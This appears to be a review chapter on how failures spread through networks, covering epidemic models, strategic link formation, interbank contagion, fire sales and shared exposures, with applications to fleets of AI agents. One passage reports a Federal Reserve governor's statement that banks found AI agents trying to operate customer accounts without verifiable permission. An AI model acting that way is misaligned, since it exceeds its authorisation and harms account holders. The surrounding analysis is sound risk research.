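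Perra and colleagues then simulated the infection on a million nodes and on networks that merged 20 or 40 steps of the same contacts. The merged networks gave the wrong threshold and epidemic size, even after a correction for their higher average degree, because they treated every link as permanently available. For AI agents, this suggests recording when each contact happened and how often each agent initiates one. With a complete record of contact times, an analyst need not assume that links change much faster or much slower than failure spreads. APS's *When Does a Disease Turn Epidemic?* describes a method by Vittoria Colizza and co-workers for calculating the threshold on networks that change arbitrarily over time.

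Perra and colleagues acknowledge that nodes in the activity-driven model have no memory, so they are no more likely to contact an old partner than a stranger. Real people return to the same partners, and AI agents with preferred suppliers would too. Repeated contacts, like fixed links, waste transmissions on partners that have already failed, so the model could overstate how easily a failure spreads among such agents.

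### Turnover that ignores infection, and avoidance

Perra and colleagues distinguish networks that change independently of the contagion from those that change in response to it. Both can have the same number of link changes per hour but opposite effects on R₀, because random swaps bring an infected node new susceptible partners, while avoidance removes the ones it has.

Suppose that links in the four-link example reshuffle instantly, but partners also recognise an infected node and drop it at a rate w per link, with no replacement. The node then causes 1.6/(1 + w/μ) new cases instead of 1.6. This falls below 1 when w exceeds 0.6μ, so moderately fast avoidance can cancel the effect of even instant turnover.

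To tell which effect dominates, an operator of AI agents would have to know why each link changed. The cause could be turnover unrelated to infection, as when a load balancer sends requests to any available agent, or avoidance, as when an agent stops using a partner after a wrong answer. The operator can't separate the two using a log that lists only who contacted whom, although comparing how quickly faulty and healthy agents lose partners would help.

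### Does machine speed make cascades worse?

Multiplying β, μ and ρ by the same number changes neither R₀ nor the share of the population that the outbreak eventually reaches. The formula for R₀ therefore gives no general reason to expect larger cascades among AI agents just because software acts faster than people. But when everything happens faster, there is less time to respond. With instant reshuffling and an R₀ of 1.6, an outbreak in a very large population grows from one case to 1,000 in about 11.5 infectious periods on average. That is 11.5 days if an infection lasts a day and 11.5 minutes if it lasts a minute.

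The outcome changes when only some of the rates speed up. The table starts from the four-link example with ρ equal to μ.

| What becomes ten times faster | New cases per case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.17 |
| Transmission, recovery and link turnover | 1.17 |
| Link turnover only | 1.51 |
| Transmission and recovery | 0.91 |
| Transmission and link turnover | 11.5 |

The last row is the most worrying for AI agents. If software restarts a faulty agent automatically, recovery may keep pace with transmission. But if an engineer has to find the fault and write a fix, recovery stays at human speed while agents exchange messages and change partners at machine speed. R₀ then rises about tenfold, and the cascade is larger as well as faster.

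People had very little time to react during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly rebounded within minutes. A joint report by the two US market regulators found that the most traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in that contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although trading in many individual shares remained disorderly until about 3 p.m.

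The five-second pause was too short for a committee to meet but long enough for trading software to react, and the regulators reported that buying interest increased during it. One episode can't establish that the pause caused the recovery, but it does show that an intervention can be fast enough if someone has automated it in advance. Proposals for circuit breakers in AI trading use the same idea.

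Bank runs have become faster too. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* attributes much of the speed to smartphone banking and social media.

A run of this kind doesn't fit anywhere between the quenched and annealed limits, because both assume that links change independently of the contagion. When a depositor withdraws everything, the withdrawal cuts a link to the bank, weakens the bank and can alarm other depositors. A snapshot taken the day before would list the deposits correctly but would be a poor predictor of where they would be a day later.

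Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could make bank runs even faster. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said agents could detect differences in yield or signs of instability and move customers' money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before banks could manage their liquidity or regulators could step in. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* notes that his warning covers legitimate agents acting for customers, so checking an agent's identity would not by itself remove the danger.

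Barr was describing a possible future run, and he was speaking for himself, not the Federal Reserve Board. He said that large banks had already found agents trying to operate customers' accounts without verifiable permission, but he did not say how many incidents there had been. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he also said in the speech that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. His argument is partly about similar agents reacting to the same signal, which no one could predict from the rate at which links change.

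Barr asked for controls including technical limits on what agents can do and explicit verification of consent for each action. If a person had to give that consent each time, the rule would also slow a run, but it would make agents somewhat less convenient and therefore less attractive. Automatic consent would not slow a run.

The Flash Crash and Silicon Valley Bank figures measure how fast losses or withdrawals grew, but the theory needs the ratio of link turnover to spreading and recovery. Counts of agent activity don't give this ratio either. BTC-ECHO cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, that AI systems triggered more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models. Despite millions of payments, the network could be almost static if each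 agent keeps paying the same few suppliers, or close to the annealed limit if agents pick the cheapest supplier each time.

An operator could compare how fast links change with how fast failure spreads by using time-stamped records of which agents dealt with each other, how long each pair kept dealing, how long a fault took to pass between them and how long repair took. Experimenters can also impose either extreme of link change on language-model agents, by fixing their contacts or by reshuffling them every round.

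## Theory: networks whose members choose their links

An experimenter who fixes or reshuffles agents' contacts decides who deals with whom, but banks, firms and some AI agents choose their own partners because they expect to gain. Economists model these choices as strategic network formation, in which each member adds or drops links to raise its own payoff. A member weighs the benefit of a link against the risk to itself, but the link also exposes its other partners, and their partners, to failures that could not have reached them before. Economists call such an uncompensated side effect an externality.

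In most of these models, members choose their links before anything fails and can't change them afterwards. The cascade therefore runs along fixed links, as in a static model. But members choose those links in response to the risk, so a change in the risk can change the network.

### A model of links and contagion

Blume, Easley and colleagues (2011), in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, give a simple version. Each member earns a from every link. It may fail on its own, with probability q, and each failed member brings down each of its partners with probability p, so failures can travel many steps. A member that fails loses the income from all its links and pays a cost b. If it has d links and an overall chance of failure φ, its expected payoff is

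π = a·d·(1 − φ) − b·φ.

Blume and colleagues call a network stable if no member would gain by dropping all its links and no unlinked pair would gain by linking. They assume that a is larger than bpq but smaller than both bp and bq. This makes a link worth having with a partner that might fail, but not with one that is certain to fail or whose failure is certain to spread.

A small example shows the externality. Suppose eight members form two separate groups of four, and each member is linked to the other three in its group. Let a = 8, b = 1,000, p = 0.25 and q = 0.01. One member from each group considers linking to the other.

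| | Links | Chance of failure | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member, groups separate | 3 | 2.05% | 3.06 |
| Each owner of the new link | 4 | 2.55% | 5.72 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 2.22% | 1.26 |
| Each member, all eight linked | 7 | 5.46% | −1.66 |

The two owners gain 2.67 each, so they form the link. The other six lose 1.80 each and cannot prevent it. Total payoff falls from 24.5 to 19.0. The first link benefits its owners whenever a is above 5.2, but it raises the total payoff only if a is above 10.9.

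Adding more links between the groups also benefits the members who add them, and if they keep doing so, all eight members end up linked to one another. Everyone is then worse off than at the start. The network is still stable, because there are no more links to add and a member that left would have an expected payoff of −10, since it could still fail on its own.

### Just past the threshold

Blume and colleagues proved general results for large populations. The critical number of links per member is about 1/p, which corresponds to an R₀ of about 1. They judge a network by the payoff of its worst-off member. In the best possible network, that payoff is about a/p, the same as a member would get from 1/p links if nothing ever failed. Members of this network have slightly more links than the critical number. In stable networks, members have added slightly more again, and the worst-off member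 gets only a tiny fraction of a/p.

The best networks they found consist of separate groups of slightly more than 1/p members, where a member is in danger only if a failure starts inside its own group. Networks of random partners can't do as well, because a member of a large random network can be at the end of a long chain of links that transmit failures, and a failure will almost certainly start somewhere on that chain. AI agents that receive random partners from a scheduler face this same risk, however carefully each chooses how many partners to have.

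The theorems need conditions that the small example meets only loosely. For example, a must be many times larger than bpq. The proof about stable networks also needs an enormous population, more than 30 trillion members if p is 0.1. The effect itself may need far fewer, since the incentive to add a harmful link already exists with eight members. The result is also about the worst-off member. Blume and colleagues describe a stable network in which one group of the ideal size keeps the highest possible payoff while the others do badly.

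The harm from contagion also depends on how members benefit from their links. In *Network Formation Under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread*, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied members who benefit from everyone they can reach, directly or through others. A few links are enough to reach a whole network, so members have less reason to keep adding them. As long as the network isn't too dense, contagion in this model reduces welfare only slightly. An agent that needs to find information somewhere in a network resembles these members, while one that earns money on each transaction is closer to the members in Blume and colleagues' model.

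### Members who foresee contagion

Erol and Vohra (2014), in *Network Formation and Systemic Risk*, are more optimistic about chosen networks. In their model, members form links by mutual consent, and each link then turns out well or badly. Every member sees all the outcomes, then either continues with its partnerships or defaults on all of them. A member may default only because it expects its partners to, so contagion spreads through a loss of confidence. When the risk of contagion is high, members form dense clusters with no links between them, which stops defaults from spreading from one cluster to another, and the network is efficient. Members avoid linking clusters because such a link would probably hurt the members who formed it.

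Erol and Vohra also assume that any group of members can jointly rearrange its links, whereas Blume and colleagues consider only single members and pairs. This assumption helps make the resulting networks efficient, but it isn't enough. In the worked example, all eight members would agree to split back into two groups, but two of them would then gain by linking the groups again. Contagion has to be severe enough to deter that pair. When Erol and Vohra lowered the risk of contagion, the networks that formed were no longer efficient.

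They also found that safer partnerships can make the system more dangerous. As good outcomes become more likely, members form more links, and the probability that everyone defaults rises. That probability starts to fall only after every pair is linked.

The eight-member example behaves similarly. If q is 0.02, no link between the groups is worth forming, so they stay separate and each member fails with probability 4.1%. Suppose better software then halves q to 0.01. A static model keeps the groups separate and predicts that the probability will fall to 2.0%. But links between the groups are now worth forming, and once all eight members are linked, the probability rises to 5.5% instead of falling.

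### What prices leave out

Prices could make a member pay for the risk it passes on. *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2014) tested this idea in a model where a lender can set an interest rate that depends on whom the borrower lends to. Suppose bank 3 lends to bank 2, which can lend to a risky bank 1. If the loan to bank 1 would do more harm than good, bank 3 offers bank 2 a lower rate for not making it, and bank 2 accepts. With three banks in a chain, the result is efficient.

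This stops working when the chain is longer. Acemoglu and colleagues arranged n banks in a ring, where each borrows from one neighbour and lends to the other. A bank's direct creditor still adjusts its rate, but the creditor's own creditors have no contract with the bank and can't influence it. Let (r − 1)k be the gain from lending an amount k instead of holding it as cash, and A the value that a default destroys. The full ring can form if (r − 1)k is above αA, but it is wasteful if (r − 1)k is below a higher threshold, ᾱA. Between the two thresholds, banks lend too much, and society would do better if one bank kept its cash, because that would break the chain of defaults.

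The same externality can also produce too few links. Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks able to lend to two borrowers might each choose only one. Lending to both would expose a bank and its creditor to more distant failures, but it would also divide losses among more banks and shorten the cascade, which would benefit banks further along. Jackson and Pernoud (2020) likewise found in *What Makes Financial Networks Special?* that firms choose too few counterparties. A regulator therefore can't assume that a network whose members choose their links becomes safer when links are removed. Because the remaining links may also change in response, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that assessing a network-based policy requires a theory of how the network forms.

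Even the efficient three-bank outcome depends on bank 3 knowing whom bank 2 lends to. Acharya and Bisin (2014) point out that a partner's exposures are generally not public, which makes the risk of dealing with that partner hard to judge. A lender that can't see those exposures can't base its price on them.

Some banks even seek out a risky position in the network because it is profitable. Farboodi (2015), in *Intermediation and Voluntary Exposure to Counterparty Risk*, modelled banks that lend to one another and keep a margin when they pass funds along. Banks with access to risky investments can offer the highest returns, so they attract funds and become the intermediaries. This produces a small, densely connected core and a large periphery, as in real interbank markets. But a risky bank that passes on funds without investing them adds risk without adding output. Its margin only moves money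 between banks, while its failure destroys value. Farboodi finds that safer banks should do more of the intermediation. The match with real markets supports her account but doesn't establish it, because hubs can appear without any profit motive, as in the activity-driven networks of Perra and colleagues.

### Partners that fail together

In *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks*, Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2021) found from German credit records for 2006 to 2014 that banks were more likely to have financial ties with banks that lent to the same firms. One might expect the opposite, since a bank could prefer partners whose troubles differ from its own.

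Elliott, Georg and Hazell explain this by risk shifting, in which owners keep the gains from a risk and others bear part of the losses. Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing because of their own loans, and one has also lent money to the other. If their failures are independent, there is a 9% chance that the borrower fails and the lender survives, in which case the lender's owners bear the loss. If the banks always fail together, the lender's owners have already lost their stake when the borrower defaults, so the lender's creditors bear the loss. Leaving contagion aside, the chance that both banks fail is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. The German data show whom banks deal with but not why. Banks that lend to the same firms might deal with each other simply because they understand each other's business better.

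An expected bailout shifts losses in a similar way. In the eight-member example, if a government will pay half the cost b of any failure, the first link between the groups benefits the members who form it whenever a is above 2.6 instead of 5.2. The link still benefits everyone combined, including taxpayers, only if a is above 10.9. The bailout lowers the cost of failure for the member that fails, which encourages links that cause more failures.

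### Supply networks at the edge of collapse

Links can also protect their owners, as when a firm has a second supplier. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled firms that each need m different inputs and have n possible suppliers for each one. Every supply relationship works with probability x. If suppliers are able to produce with probability r, their customer can produce with probability

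(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The inner part is the chance that at least one supplier of a given input delivers, and the firm needs all m inputs. Each supplier depends on its own suppliers in the same way, so the formula applies at every stage of the chain.

With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the formula gives a critical x of 27/32, or about 0.844. In a very long chain, 79% of firms can produce at that value of x, but none can just below it. Elliott, Golub and Leduc compare this with a spot market, where firms can approach any supplier that is currently working and only the delivery may fail.

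| Share of firms able to produce | x = 0.85 | x = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot market | 96% | 95% |
| Specific suppliers, 10 stages | 87% | 83% |
| Specific suppliers, very long chain | 86% | 0% |

The collapse takes about 50 stages at x = 0.84, so it is a concern for very long chains. The decline would be modest for a task that passes through ten firms or AI agents. The collapse also depends on production needing several hard-to-replace inputs, because with only one, output falls to zero gradually.

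Elliott, Golub and Leduc then let firms pay to make their relationships more reliable. If production is profitable enough, firms invest enough to stay clear of the cliff, and if it is very unprofitable, they invest nothing. Across a range of profitability in between, they settle almost exactly at the edge. (The proof covers three or more inputs, and numerical results suggest that two are enough.) Firms reach the edge through strategic choice, unlike populations that drift to a critical point without it. A firm pays the full cost of its reliability, but its customers and their customers share the benefit. A planner acting for everyone would never stop at the edge, because a slightly higher x brings a very large gain there.

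Such a network withstands accidents at individual firms well but is vulnerable to a small shock that affects all relationships at once, such as tighter credit or slower courts. Even firms that know such a shock could come may invest too little, because each relies on the others to invest. The model assumes that firms can't strengthen or replace relationships once the shock arrives.

### AI agents that choose partners

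AI agents that can find a working replacement at once are closer to the spot market, which has no point of sudden collapse. As with avoidance, this protects them only if they can tell which partners work. They also lose this protection if they depend on partners with special permissions, data or a shared history, because such partners are as hard to replace as specialised suppliers.

How agents select partners also affects which results apply to them. A price can reflect the risk a partner poses to its direct customer, and an agent could offer better terms to a partner that promises not to delegate the task further. The agent would need a way to check that promise, and the price would still leave out risks several steps away. Agents that select partners by speed ignore risk. Many of them may also choose the same fast partner, which then becomes a hub like Farboodi's intermediaries, though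 for a different reason.

Reputation works better for frequent failures than for rare ones. In the eight-member example, the first link between the groups raises its owners' chance of failure from 2.05% to 2.55%. An agent that learned only from its own results would need about 14,000 rounds with the link and 14,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But it would notice the extra income of 8 almost at once. The equilibrium models assume that members already know these risks. Agents that learn by trial may form links that even a selfish, well-informed member would refuse, or drop a good partner after one unlucky failure. Experiments on partner choice can show which mistake is more common.

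The definition of stability also assumes that only one member or one pair changes links at a time, but copies of the same model with similar prompts would probably all make the same choice. If the eight members are copies and take this into account, they are choosing between 3.06 each in separate groups and −1.66 each with everyone linked, so they should keep the groups apart. If each copy treats the others' choices as fixed, all 16 possible links between the groups could appear at once.

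Shared models can also make failures coincide. Erol and Vohra found that members link to everyone when shocks are perfectly correlated. If a flaw makes all eight members fail together in 1% of rounds, and they never fail otherwise, links between them add no risk. Each member of the fully linked network has an expected payoff of 45.4. Splitting the members into groups would reduce their income and wouldn't save any of them from the flaw.

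## Theory: how reactions to losses create further losses

Members that choose their links in advance may still react once failures begin. Simulations of defaults in real banking systems mostly left out such reactions and usually found little contagion. Yet the crisis that followed the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was the worst since the Great Depression.

Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed more than 15 such studies. Most of them removed one bank, made its creditors write off a fixed share of their claims, and counted the banks that failed as a result. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger. In the worst cases for Belgium, Italy and the UK, the banks that failed held 16% to 20% of the system's assets. In the worst German case, they held about three quarters, but this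 fell to 15% when the model included the guarantees that protected many German banks. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on interbank loans, although the collapse of Germany's Herstatt bank in 1974 came close to causing such a failure.

The 2008 crisis did not contradict the models on this narrow question. Upper notes that no major institution failed because of its direct losses on Lehman. This is weak support, however, because governments rescued almost every other important institution that was about to fail. The models did not capture most of what made the crisis severe, including a run on large money market funds and a general reluctance to lend.

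### A limit on losses from defaults

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, explain why defaults alone add so little. They compare a network of financial institutions with the same institutions after all links between them have gone, leaving each one's equity unchanged. The ratio of expected losses with links to expected losses without them is at most

1 + Σδᵢcᵢ / [(1 − β⁺)Σcᵢ].

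Here cᵢ is the value of institution i's assets outside the network, and δᵢ is the probability that a shock to those assets wipes out its equity. β⁺ is the largest share of its debts that any institution owes to others in the network. Creditors lose nothing until a borrower's equity is gone, so most losses don't spread when δᵢ is small. When an institution defaults, creditors outside the network bear at least a share 1 − β⁺ of the shortfall, so the loss shrinks at each step.

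Glasserman and Young estimated β⁺ at 0.43 from 2011 data on European banks. At that value, links between banks raise expected losses by at most 1.75% if no bank has more than a 1% chance of failing from its own shock. The limit rises to only 4.2% if bankruptcy destroys another 50 cents for every dollar of shortfall.

The bound holds for any arrangement of links, so rewiring alone cannot violate it as long as the probabilities, outside assets and β⁺ stay the same. But it is an average over good and bad years, and it does not cover shock distributions in which extreme losses are especially common. If the chance of failure were 20% instead of 1%, as it might be in a crisis, the bound would rise to 35%.

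For the A-B-C example, the formula gives no limit because A and B owe all their debts inside the network and β⁺ is 1. Under another of Glasserman and Young's results, a shock to A can bring down B only if it is at least A's equity plus B's equity divided by the share of A's debts owed inside the network. This minimum is 10 + 45/1 = 55, so the shock of 50 is slightly too small.

Glasserman and Young argue that for contagion to cause large losses, it needs other channels, such as forced asset sales, a general tightening of credit and a loss of confidence. Their basic model also leaves out the markdowns that creditors make on a weak borrower's debt before it defaults. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that such markdowns caused about two thirds of the losses from counterparty credit risk in the crisis, and actual defaults only a third.

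### When C wants its money back

B survived A's default with equity of 5 because the clearing model counted B's outside assets at their full value of 45. That valuation is reasonable if C renews its loan and B can keep the assets. Suppose instead that A's default alarms C, which refuses to renew. B must then sell the assets quickly, at a 20% discount, and raises only 36. With the 60 it received from A, B has 96 to repay a debt of 100, so it fails.

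| Equity lost | C renews | C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 59 |

The links and the original shock are the same in both columns. The extra loss of 9 is the discount on B's assets. If their price later recovers, the buyer gains that 9, so society as a whole may not lose it, but B has still failed.

The outcome depends on the discount, which a map of debts does not include. B survives if the discount is below about 11% and fails if it is higher. C also hurts itself by refusing, because it would have received the full 100 if it had waited.

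### Shared risk limits

In this example the original shock comes from outside, but C's reaction adds to it. In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the title term for shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself. They argue that the greatest damage in financial markets comes from such shocks, and cite three episodes: the 1987 stock market crash, the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the dollar's collapse against the yen in October 1998. Three chosen cases can show that the mechanism operates, but not that it usually does more damage than outside shocks.

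Risk limits are one way that losses create further losses. Many traders must keep their value-at-risk below a fixed amount. Value-at-risk is the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. If measured volatility doubles, the value-at-risk of a position roughly doubles too, and a trader already at the limit must sell about half the position. One trader's sale hardly moves the market, but if most traders have similar limits, they sell at the same time. This lowers prices and raises volatility, so the limits force them to sell again.

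Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the resulting level of risk as a fixed point, where the risk that traders perceive equals the risk that their actions produce. Suppose outside news alone would give a daily volatility of 1%, and traders' reactions add half a percentage point for each point of volatility they perceive. Volatility then settles at 2%, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If more traders adopt the same limits and the reaction strengthens from 0.5 to 0.75, volatility settles at 4%, although the news is no worse. A risk manager who still relied on the earlier measurement of 2% would underestimate volatility by half.

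*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* compares simulated markets with and without value-at-risk constraints on traders. Prices were lower, troughs were deeper and longer, and volatility was higher in the markets with the constraints. These results come from a model, so they support the direction of the effect more than its size in any real market.

### Leverage targets

Banks and funds that invest borrowed money often manage risk by controlling their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. Suppose a group of funds holds assets of 100, owes 90 and aims for a leverage of 10. If prices fall by 1%, assets fall to 99 and equity to 9, so leverage rises to 11. To get back to 10, the funds must sell assets worth 9 and use the money to repay debt.

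Suppose selling 9 lowers the price by another 0.5%, and smaller sales lower it proportionally less. For simplicity, the funds receive the price from just before each drop.

| Round | Price fall | Equity after the fall | Assets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 8.55 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 8.36 | 1.73 |
| All later rounds | 0.16% | 8.22 | 1.23 |

The price falls by almost 1.9% in total, and the funds lose 1.8 of equity instead of 1. If the market is half as liquid, so that selling 9 lowers the price by 1% instead of 0.5%, the total fall is about 5% and the equity loss more than doubles to 4.1.

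Real banks may also lower their leverage targets during a downturn. Caccioli describes Adrian and Shin's argument in *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010) that value-at-risk limits lead banks to raise leverage when markets are calm and reduce it when they are volatile. If volatility lowers the target in the example from 10 to 8, the first sale is 27 instead of 9. Under the same limits, rising prices and low volatility during a boom encourage banks to borrow and buy more, which pushes prices up further.

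A bank that sells assets early to control its leverage is acting prudently by its own standards, but Caccioli reports that such banks make the modelled system less stable than passive banks, which sell only once they are insolvent. The harder the active banks try to reach their target leverage, the less stable the system becomes, and their sales also hurt other holders of the same assets.

### Hoarded cash

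A bank that needs cash can also call in its own loans, which passes the shortage on to its borrowers. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia built this reaction into a network model in *Complexity, Concentration, and Contagion* (2011).

In a hypothetical chain of banks, each has borrowed 20 from the bank before it, lent 20 to the next and kept 5 in spare cash. The first bank's lender demands its 20 back. If each bank spends its spare cash first, the first calls in only 15 from the second, which calls in 10 from the third, which calls in 5 from the fourth. The fourth can pay this from its own cash, so the shortage ends there.

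Now suppose that each bank is worried and keeps its 5. Each in turn calls in the full 20, until the demand reaches a bank that must sell assets or default. The banks have as much cash in total as before, but the shortage spreads along the whole chain because they won't spend it. No bank has lost money on a loan, so a model of defaults would predict no contagion.

Two simulations that Upper reviews suggest how large such shortages might be. When Furfine removed the largest lender from the US market for overnight loans between banks, as many as 50 institutions fell short by more than 10% of what they had borrowed there. Upper considers this estimate too high because the simulation left out other sources of cash. Müller simulated Swiss banks calling in all their interbank loans at once. Banks with almost 90% of the system's assets could not pay on time, but the banks that became insolvent held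 just under 5% of assets. A complete withdrawal is an extreme assumption, but the gap between the two figures shows that a test of solvency alone can miss most of the payment failures in a run.

### Lenders who can't see the network

C might refuse to renew even if B is sound, because C doesn't know that. Suppose C expects to recover 96 if it withdraws now. If it renews, it expects 100 from a solvent B but only 50 from an insolvent one. Withdrawing is then better if C thinks there is more than an 8% chance that B is insolvent.

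In normal times C may need to know only how much equity B has. After a large default elsewhere, C also needs to know whether B lent to the failed bank, or to a bank that did. If every bank has five borrowers, C would have to check five banks one step beyond B, 25 at the second step and 125 at the third. Caballero and Simsek (2013) modelled this problem in *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity*. Banks in their model know too little about distant exposures, and when trouble starts, even healthy ones may hold on to cash and sell assets they would otherwise have bought.

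Upper's account of 2008 fits this mechanism. Direct losses on Lehman did not bring down any major institution, but uncertainty about who had lent to Lehman and other weak firms caused gridlock. He suggests that data on major investment banks' exposures, together with a simulation model, might have reduced the uncertainty. A static map of exposures could then have helped even if its forecast of defaults was incomplete, because lenders who could see a borrower was safe would have had less reason to withdraw.

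A static map of interbank exposures may also predict where withdrawals will occur. Upper cites a study by Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde, which found that after an Indian cooperative bank failed, depositors withdrew more from banks with larger exposures to it. These depositors seem to have reacted to real links, so static data would have identified the banks most at risk of a run, though not the size of the run.

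### Reactions that stop a cascade

Some reactions reduce losses. If a buyer with spare cash buys B's assets at a 5% discount instead of 20%, B raises 42.75, repays C in full and survives with equity of 2.75. In Müller's simulations, banks that could draw on credit lines from one another suffered less contagion overall, although each loan took cash from the lender. Governments also rescue banks. Upper cites a study of 104 bank failures, mainly of large banks, in which almost three quarters involved some kind of bailout. A model that leaves out rescues can therefore overstate contagion, while leaving out runs can have the opposite effect.

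A reaction that stabilizes a market may later destabilize it. Caccioli describes a model by Thurner and colleagues in which funds borrow to buy underpriced assets, which normally steadies the market after small disturbances. But their lender caps their leverage, and once a fund has reached the cap, a small fall in price can force it to sell. The sale lowers the price further and may force other funds to sell too, so the funds amplify large disturbances.

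The speed of a reaction also matters. In work by Aymanns and colleagues, also reviewed by Caccioli, giving a leveraged investor more time to repay was the most effective way to stabilize the system. Limits based on value-at-risk worked well when the banking sector was small and had low leverage, because its sales hardly moved prices, but they destabilized the system when the sector was large and highly leveraged.

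### More rules, more unknowns

Network models can include these reactions. A modeller can add a discount for quick sales, a leverage target or a rule for when lenders withdraw, and then run the cascade as before. Glasserman and Young added bankruptcy costs and falling confidence to the clearing model, and many of the newer models that Caccioli reviews also include such reactions. Caccioli considers a fixed network adequate for stress tests over short periods.

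But the answer depends heavily on the added rules. In DebtRank, an algorithm that Caccioli describes, a lender writes down its claim by the same percentage as the borrower's loss of equity. Suppose A loses only 2 of its original equity of 10. In the clearing model the total loss is 2, because A can still pay everyone. Under DebtRank, B writes down its claim on A by 20%, or 20, which is 44% of B's equity. C then writes down its claim on B by 44, and the total loss is 66, which is 33 times the loss in the clearing model for the same network and shock. Small losses have less effect in later versions of DebtRank, but the modeller has to decide how much less.

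Upper thinks the main weakness of the simulations he surveyed is that they do not model how banks behave. The banks "sit tight" while their counterparties weaken. He still thinks the simulations can indicate whether defaults could spread and which banks might start a cascade. In his own work on German data, some banks appeared dangerous however he specified the model. But he does not think the simulations are ready for stress tests or for comparing policies in a crisis.

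Adding behaviour might not solve this, in his view, because it is probably impossible to know in advance which reactions will matter. Before 2008, a modeller could have included a run on money market funds after one fund's assets fell below the face value of its shares, but had little reason to choose that detail over many others. Researchers can measure some reactions of AI agents directly, for example by having AI investors play a redemption game. This would help them set the strength of the reactions they thought to test, but wouldn't tell them which others to include.

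## Theory and measurement: shared exposures that spread failure without links

Units that don't deal with one another can still fail together if they have a common exposure, such as dependence on the same asset, model, supplier or signal. A map of who deals with whom doesn't show these exposures. A shared component may break, as when a faulty update to a language model disables every agent that runs on it. Similar agents may also react in the same way to the same news, as traders with shared risk limits do, even when nothing has broken.

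### A thousand agents and one fault

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each fails on a given day with probability 1%. If failures are independent, an average of ten agents fail per day, and more than 20 very rarely fail on the same day. The probability that 100 or more do is about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

Now suppose that half of the 1% comes from a fault in a model that all the agents share. The fault occurs on about one day in 200 and causes all 1,000 agents to fail. On other days about five agents fail, independently of one another. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, and the average is still ten failures a day.

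Watching the whole fleet may not reveal the difference either. The shared fault has a 61% chance of never occurring in 100 days. The operator would then see about five failures a day, with no sign of a common cause, and would think the fleet safer than it is. Even if only a hundredth of each agent's failure probability came from the shared model, all 1,000 agents would still fail together on one day in 10,000.

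### Banks that hold the same assets

In finance the shared component is often an asset, and the banks that depend on it can also lower its value by selling. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, modelled this as a network of banks and assets, with a link wherever a bank holds an asset. The banks do not lend to one another. A bank fails when its losses exceed its equity, and it is then forced to sell everything it holds in a fire sale, which lowers prices for the other holders.

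For each pair of banks, the model needs the probability that the failure of bank j would ruin bank i:

B_ij = probability that Σₐ (i's holding of asset a) × (fall in a's price when j sells) > i's equity.

These probabilities form a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which failures multiply from one round to the next, like R₀ for an infection. A cascade can grow if this eigenvalue is above 1.

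In the main example, selling 10% of an asset lowers its price by 10%, and banks have a leverage of 20, so a loss of 5% on its portfolio wipes a bank out. If there are as many banks as assets, and every bank divides its money equally among the same number of randomly chosen assets, the method gives these values:

| Assets per bank | New failures per failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
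| 4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.1 |

A bank with one asset can't spread a price fall from that asset to another. A bank with two or three can, and each holding is still large enough for a fall in one price to make the bank fail. With five or six, most banks survive a fall in any single asset. Lower leverage also helps. At three assets per bank, halving leverage from 20 to 10 reduces the factor from 4.9 to 0.3.

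The condition is sufficient for large cascades but not necessary, because it ignores banks that would survive one failure but not two. Caccioli and colleagues also simulated 10,000 banks that held different numbers of assets from a pool of 10,000. Large cascades occurred only within a range of average diversification somewhat wider than the theory predicted. Near the top of that range, large cascades were rare, but almost every bank failed when one happened.

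### Austrian banks

Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2002), in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, compared common exposure with contagion through loans. They subjected a model of the Austrian banking system to changes in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and the business cycle, and separated the banks that these changes ruined directly from those that failed because other banks had failed. In the 2006 journal version, they concluded that the correlation between banks' portfolios was the main source of systemic risk. They found that contagion was rare but could destroy a major part of the banking system, and that limiting it required low bankruptcy costs and efficient crisis management.

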